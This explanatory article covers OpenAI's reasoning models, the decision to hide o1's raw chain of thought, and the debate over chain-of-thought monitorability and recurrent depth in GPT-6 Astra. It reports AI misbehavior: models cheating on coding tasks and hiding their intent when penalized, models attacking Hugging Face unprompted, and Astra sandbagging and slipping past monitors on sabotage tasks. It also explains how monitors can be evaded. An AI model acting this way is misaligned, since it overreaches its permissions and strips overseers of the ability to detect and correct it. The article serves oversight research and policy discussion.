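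Suppose a company wants a model to score 70% on some test. It can train a large model that answers quickly, train a smaller one that thinks for longer, or use whatever mix of the two approaches is cheapest. Having the option of longer thinking can't raise the minimum cost of reaching that score. But Chen added that OpenAI intended "to push compute aggressively into both" training and thinking time, so any savings would go into better models rather than lower spending.

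The argument leaves out who pays and how often. A developer pays for training once and can spread the cost over every user, but thinking costs money each time someone asks a question. Long thinking is therefore worth paying for on a rare, hard problem, but not on something millions of people ask every day.

The price of a given ability did fall quickly on the ARC puzzles. In April 2025, o3 scored 2.9% on ARC-AGI-2 at $2.52 per puzzle. In December, according to ARC Prize, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 37.6% at $2.20 per puzzle. That supports Chen's forecast about prices but not necessarily the explanation, since the two models came from different companies and differed in far more than how long they thought.

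The GPT-6 Astra table is closer to a direct test, because the model stays the same. In the standard setup, going from no reasoning to maximum effort raised the score by 27 points and cut the total cost almost in half, probably because working out how a game works leads to fewer wasted moves. A single question with a single answer has no moves to save, so o3's doubled cost at medium effort is the more relevant example there.

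### Chen on scaling since o1

By September 2025, OpenAI had moved thinking time into its main product. In *From Vibe Coding to Vibe Researching* (2025), a joint interview, Chen and Pachocki presented GPT-5 as an attempt to bring reasoning to the mainstream. Until then, users had to choose between GPT models that answered at once and o-series models that thought for a long time. OpenAI wanted GPT-5 to adjust its thinking time to each request. According to the interview, OpenAI's previous coding models had spent too long on easy problems and not long enough on the hardest ones. This fits what ARC Prize had seen in o3, and it suggests that some of the earlier models' thinking time was wasted.

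They estimated that models could then handle problems that took about one to five hours of reasoning. They wanted to extend that and eventually build an automated researcher. Since a research project takes months, on this view thinking time can still be scaled much further.

Chen never presented thinking time as a replacement for pretraining. In *OpenAI’s Research Playbook*, he said people had announced the end of pretraining many times because of some bottleneck, and that better engineering or a new research idea had always overcome it. That record is weaker evidence about the next bottleneck, though, and OpenAI's plans depend on scaling continuing to work. The company still has one group that uses pretraining to give models knowledge of the world and another that uses reinforcement learning to teach them to reason with it.

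The interviewer also asked why models that excel in olympiads fail at mundane tasks. Chen gave reasons largely unrelated to thinking time. He said that vision comes more naturally to people and that models lack much of the context a person brings to a task. People also apply lessons from one task to the next, an ability that Chen said many researchers were still working on. Letting a model take in more text is difficult and expensive, so many coding products use compaction, which compresses the model's insights and working state. The adapter that took GPT-6 Astra from 62.7% to 99.9% also relies partly on compaction.

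## Why OpenAI hid the raw chain of thought, and what followed

People who used o1-preview in ChatGPT saw only a model-written summary of the chain of thought it wrote before answering. Developers who used it through OpenAI's programming interface saw no reasoning. OpenAI published a few chains of thought as examples in the launch post and explained why it was withholding the rest.

Chen seems not to have commented publicly on this decision. His remark about a "competitive research secret" concerned how o1 worked, not what users should see. OpenAI explained the decision publicly, as did Pachocki in 2026.

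### OpenAI's argument

The main reason OpenAI gave was monitoring. If a chain of thought is legible (a person can read it) and faithful (it reflects how the model reached its answer), the company can use it to learn what the model is trying to do. OpenAI gave the example of checking for signs that a model is manipulating the user. The answer alone might not reveal this, because manipulation can look like helpful advice.

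Monitoring works only if training does not reward the model for censoring its chain of thought. OpenAI therefore wrote that it could not train the chain of thought to follow company policy or to please users. If a grader deducts a point whenever a model writes that it is about to cheat, the model can avoid the penalty equally well by not cheating or by not mentioning it.

But without such training, a chain of thought may contain things a company doesn't want its product to tell people. A model deciding whether to refuse a question about poisons might write down some of the dangerous details. OpenAI hid the text because it did not want to show users "an unaligned chain of thought."

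The company also said it had weighed user experience and competitive advantage, but it did not rank the factors. It acknowledged that hiding the chain had disadvantages. To make up for some of them, it was teaching the model to repeat any useful ideas from the chain in its answer.

The last step of the argument is the weakest, because OpenAI could leave the reasoning alone, as monitoring requires, and still show users the raw text with a warning. Pachocki gave the missing reason in *An Alien Mind*, where he wrote that OpenAI hid o1-preview's chain of thought "to protect it from supervision pressure in the long term". Presumably OpenAI feared that users would complain about offensive or embarrassing passages and that it would end up training the model not to write them. That is plausible, since training on user approval led ChatGPT to flatter users for a time in 2025.

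OpenAI was also unsure about the argument's starting premise. In the o1 system card, its report on the model's safety, OpenAI wrote that it was "wary" that chains of thought might not be fully legible and faithful "in the future or even now".

### Complaints and suspicions

Willison, who builds software on language models, called the policy "a big step backwards". Developers paid the same rate for the hidden tokens as for the answer, and OpenAI suggested allowing about 25,000 of them for requests that needed a lot of reasoning. At o1-preview's price of $60 per million output tokens, that was up to $1.50 per request for text developers never saw. When an answer was wrong, they also couldn't look for the step where the reasoning failed.

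A summary only partly solves this, because a reader can't check it against the original. *Making AI's Thinking More Transparent* (2025), a post from the Social Science Research Council, argues that hiding the chain affects not only users but also outside auditors, who have to evaluate a model after its release. OpenAI could give auditors access to the chain without showing it to everyone, and it did so at least once, when outside evaluators investigated a serious incident in 2026.

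Within days of the launch, Ars Technica reported that OpenAI had emailed warnings to people who tried to get o1 to reveal its reasoning, and had threatened to cut off their access. One recipient was Marco Figueroa, who ran a Mozilla program that pays people to find flaws in AI systems. He complained that the warning got in the way of safety research.

Many people suspected that the real motive was commercial. Willison took "competitive advantage" to mean that OpenAI didn't want rivals to train their models on o1's reasoning. DeepSeek soon showed how well this practice, called distillation, works. It trained an existing 32-billion-parameter model on text written by R1, and the smaller model scored 72.6% on the 2024 AIME with a single try. A model of the same size that DeepSeek trained directly with reinforcement learning scored 47%. A large collection of o1's raw chains would therefore have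 been valuable to a competitor.

Pachocki replies in a footnote to his essay that preventing distillation was a secondary reason and that monitoring was always the bigger priority. He helped make the decision and was writing two years later, so this isn't independent evidence. Either motive would have favored hiding the chain in 2024, so the decision doesn't show which mattered more. A better test is whether OpenAI kept training pressure off the chain, which it had no commercial reason to do. Pachocki writes that the company has "strived to maintain" that rule.

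### Safety rules in the chain of thought

The launch post seems to contradict itself on this rule. OpenAI wrote that it could not train policy compliance onto the chain of thought, but also that it had taught the model its safety rules and how to reason about them in the chain of thought, and that this worked well.

OpenAI (2024) calls the method deliberative alignment, and a paper it published that December explains how the two statements fit together. A model given the safety rules wrote chains of thought that applied them. The researchers selected good examples and trained the model to write similar chains without seeing the rules. During the reinforcement learning that followed, the grader judged the safety of the final answer but could not see the chain, so the model had no direct incentive at that stage to make its reasoning look good. But the earlier stage did shape the chain, because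 the model learned to imitate approved examples. OpenAI's statement is accurate about rewards but too broad if it covers all training.

OpenAI reported large safety gains. StrongREJECT measures how well a model resists jailbreaks, which are prompts written to trick it into breaking its rules. OpenAI scored each model against the most effective tenth of the attacks for each request. GPT-4o scored 0.22 and o1-preview 0.84, where 1 means every response was safe. On a separate set of jailbreaks collected from people, GPT-4o responded safely 77% of the time and o1-preview 96%.

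o1-preview did not get these scores by refusing everything. On XSTest, a set of harmless requests that sound dangerous, it complied 97.6% of the time, compared with 92.4% for GPT-4o. However, the two models differed in much more than their safety training, so we can't credit the whole gain to the lessons in the chain of thought. StrongREJECT also uses known attacks, and people keep inventing new ones.

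### Fuller summaries after R1

When DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, anyone could read its full chain of thought, and OpenAI came under pressure to show more. At the end of that month Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's chief product officer, told users on Reddit that the company would soon show much more of its models' reasoning. Weil was undecided about showing all of it, because competitors could use it for distillation. He did not cite monitoring as a reason there, which suggests that the commercial reason still mattered.

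On February 6, OpenAI began showing longer and more detailed summaries for o3-mini, a small reasoning model it had just released. The model reviewed its raw chain of thought, removed unsafe content and simplified complicated ideas before users saw the summary. Users still couldn't compare the summary with the raw chain.

R1 showed that a company could publish raw reasoning without an obvious disaster. It is weaker evidence against OpenAI's monitoring argument, because DeepSeek had trained R1 to write readable chains, while OpenAI was worried about showing chains that nobody had cleaned up.

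### Monitoring becomes a shared aim

In July 2025, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organizations published a position paper, *Chain of Thought Monitorability*. Monitorability is how well a reader of the chain of thought can tell what a model is doing and why. Chen and Pachocki are co-authors. With dozens of names on the paper, we can't tell what Chen contributed, but his co-authorship is the clearest sign that he shares the aim of keeping reasoning readable.

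The authors argue that models that think in human language give overseers a rare chance to spot an intention to misbehave. They concede that some misbehavior will go unnoticed, as with every other known method of oversight. They also warn that this chance is fragile, and ask developers to consider how their training and design decisions affect it. *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the paper asks developers to evaluate and report monitorability, and that the European Union's code of practice turns this request into a filing to its AI Office.

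OpenAI's own tests were encouraging at first. The company's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reported that reading a model's chain of thought can catch misbehavior far more effectively than watching only its actions and answers. In March 2026, OpenAI still described its models' reasoning as "generally interpretable and easy to monitor".

The best evidence for leaving the chain of thought alone is an experiment OpenAI published in March 2025, in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*. The researchers read a model's chain of thought and caught it cheating on programming tasks. When they penalized it for writing about cheating, it learned to hide its intent and often kept cheating.

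Google later reported a similar result from an accident. "Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely", published on October 13, 2026, describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was mistakenly applied to the model's written reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, while the share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone reading the chains might have thought the problem was going away. Both results are what one would expect from OpenAI's 2024 argument, and they support the rule against training the chain to look acceptable. They are much weaker evidence about whether users should be allowed to read it.

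### The dispute over Astra

By then a different threat had come up. On September 1, 2026, two days before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that OpenAI had used a technique called recurrent depth, or a looped transformer, which would leave less of the model's thinking in view.

A language model passes data through a stack of layers before it writes each token. The number of layers the data passes through in a row, called the depth, limits how many steps of computation can build on each other before the model has to write something down. With recurrent depth, the data goes through some of the layers more than once:

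depth = layers + (passes − 1) × looped layers

A model with 100 layers that loops through 50 of them has a depth of 150 with two passes and 1,050 with 20. With 20 passes, it could work through a long argument without writing any of it. Researchers call this unwritten internal reasoning "neuralese". Recurrent depth is attractive because it gets more out of a smaller, cheaper model.

The report alarmed safety researchers. Ryan Greenblatt wrote that, if true, it "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date" (Hashim, 2026, *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*). Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, accused the company of apparently crossing one of the industry's few red lines.

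They had a recent reason to worry, because that July several of OpenAI's models had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, without anyone telling them to. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a Washington think tank, said in *AI experts worry OpenAI's Astra model may be a dangerous step* (Kahn, 2026) that reading the models' chains of thought was one of the few ways OpenAI and outside evaluators could work out what had happened.

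Several of the critics Kahn spoke to were worried less about Astra itself than that OpenAI would make the technique normal, competitors would copy it, and someone would keep adding passes until the reasoning was completely opaque. This fear is reasonable because, as the formula shows, going from two passes to 20 doesn't require a new invention, although training such a model might be difficult.

Pachocki replied within a day that the depth of OpenAI's current leading models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". GPT-4, released in 2023, could do little complicated reasoning without writing it out. If Astra has at most twice the depth, it still has to write down much of its work. Pachocki did not deny that OpenAI used recurrence. He said he wanted to prevent "a race into unmonitorability" set off by confused reporting (Semafor, *Astra kicks off AI monitoring debate*, 2026).

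This is a good answer to the charge that Astra thinks in neuralese, but it doesn't settle whether people can still monitor the model. Depth limits the number of consecutive steps, but not how much a better-trained model can do in each. Greenblatt wrote after the release that Astra appeared able to solve hard competition math problems without writing out its reasoning. Pachocki also expected monitoring to get harder, but for reasons that didn't depend on changes in architecture.

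### What OpenAI has published since

OpenAI's figures support part of the critics' concern. In its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged that Astra was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra was less likely to write down incriminating information and better at controlling what its chain of thought contained. When researchers gave the models instructions about how to write their reasoning, Astra followed them in 60.9% of medium-length chains, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for the older GPT-5.5 Thinking.

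When OpenAI told Astra to avoid detection, the model could deliberately do badly on an evaluation without the monitors noticing, and it sometimes got past them on sabotage tasks. The researchers found no sign that it could hide complicated reasoning inside ordinary-looking text. They concluded that the danger was probably limited to tasks that need little written reasoning.

OpenAI also reported that Astra was better aligned than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra got about half as many flags as Sol for the more serious kinds of misbehavior. But a model that reveals less may also get fewer flags, so this result is reassuring only to the extent that the monitoring still works. OpenAI wrote that it would not accept further loss of monitoring "beyond a limit", but Gizmodo noted that it didn't define the limit.

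The Stack reported that the company was confident that architectural changes had not caused the decline. Raschka also doubts that looping caused Astra's short chains, and thinks a stronger model makes fewer mistakes and so needs less written reasoning. That may well explain the length of the chains, but not why Astra became so much better at controlling what it wrote.

In *An Alien Mind*, published three days after the release, Pachocki gave three causes for the decline. First, models now mix their reasoning with messages to people, other AI systems and software tools, and OpenAI has to supervise many of those exchanges, so the unsupervised chain is less clearly separated from the rest. Second, the models have become better at reasoning about their own reasoning. Third, improved pretraining has made them smarter even when they don't write out their reasoning.

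OpenAI followed this with a study of the causes in November. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), Jeffrey Wang and colleagues, with Pachocki as one of the advisers, examined how well models reason without a written chain and how well they control the chain when they write one. Models with lower perplexity after pretraining did better without writing. Perplexity is a measure of prediction error:

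perplexity = e^(average error)

An average error of 0.7 gives a perplexity of about 2, so the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by models could increase control over the chain of thought. The researchers called both abilities imperfect stand-ins for monitorability, but concluded that models will become harder to monitor as they become more intelligent.

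They also found that some architectural changes improve unwritten reasoning. This is consistent with OpenAI's account of Astra, since a technique that generally has this effect can still add little in a model that uses it sparingly. But the finding supports the critics' view that the design of future models matters.

The pretraining result is the more awkward one for OpenAI. Chen wants to put more computing power into both pretraining and reasoning, but if better pretraining lets a model do more without writing, ordinary progress in pretraining will make the model's reasoning harder to monitor. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026), an outside review of the evidence, reached a similar conclusion on December 5 and urged all the leading developers to publish how their models' perplexity relates to what they can do without a chain of thought.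 Three days earlier, the British government's AI Security Institute had reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AISI, 2026) that several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable were weakening in its own tests.

Chen said in Taipei in November 2024, long before Astra, that something other than language might come later. The attendee's notes record no mention of monitoring. The position paper that Chen co-wrote eight months later deals with a drawback of such a change, which is that people could be unable to read a medium that suits a model better than language.
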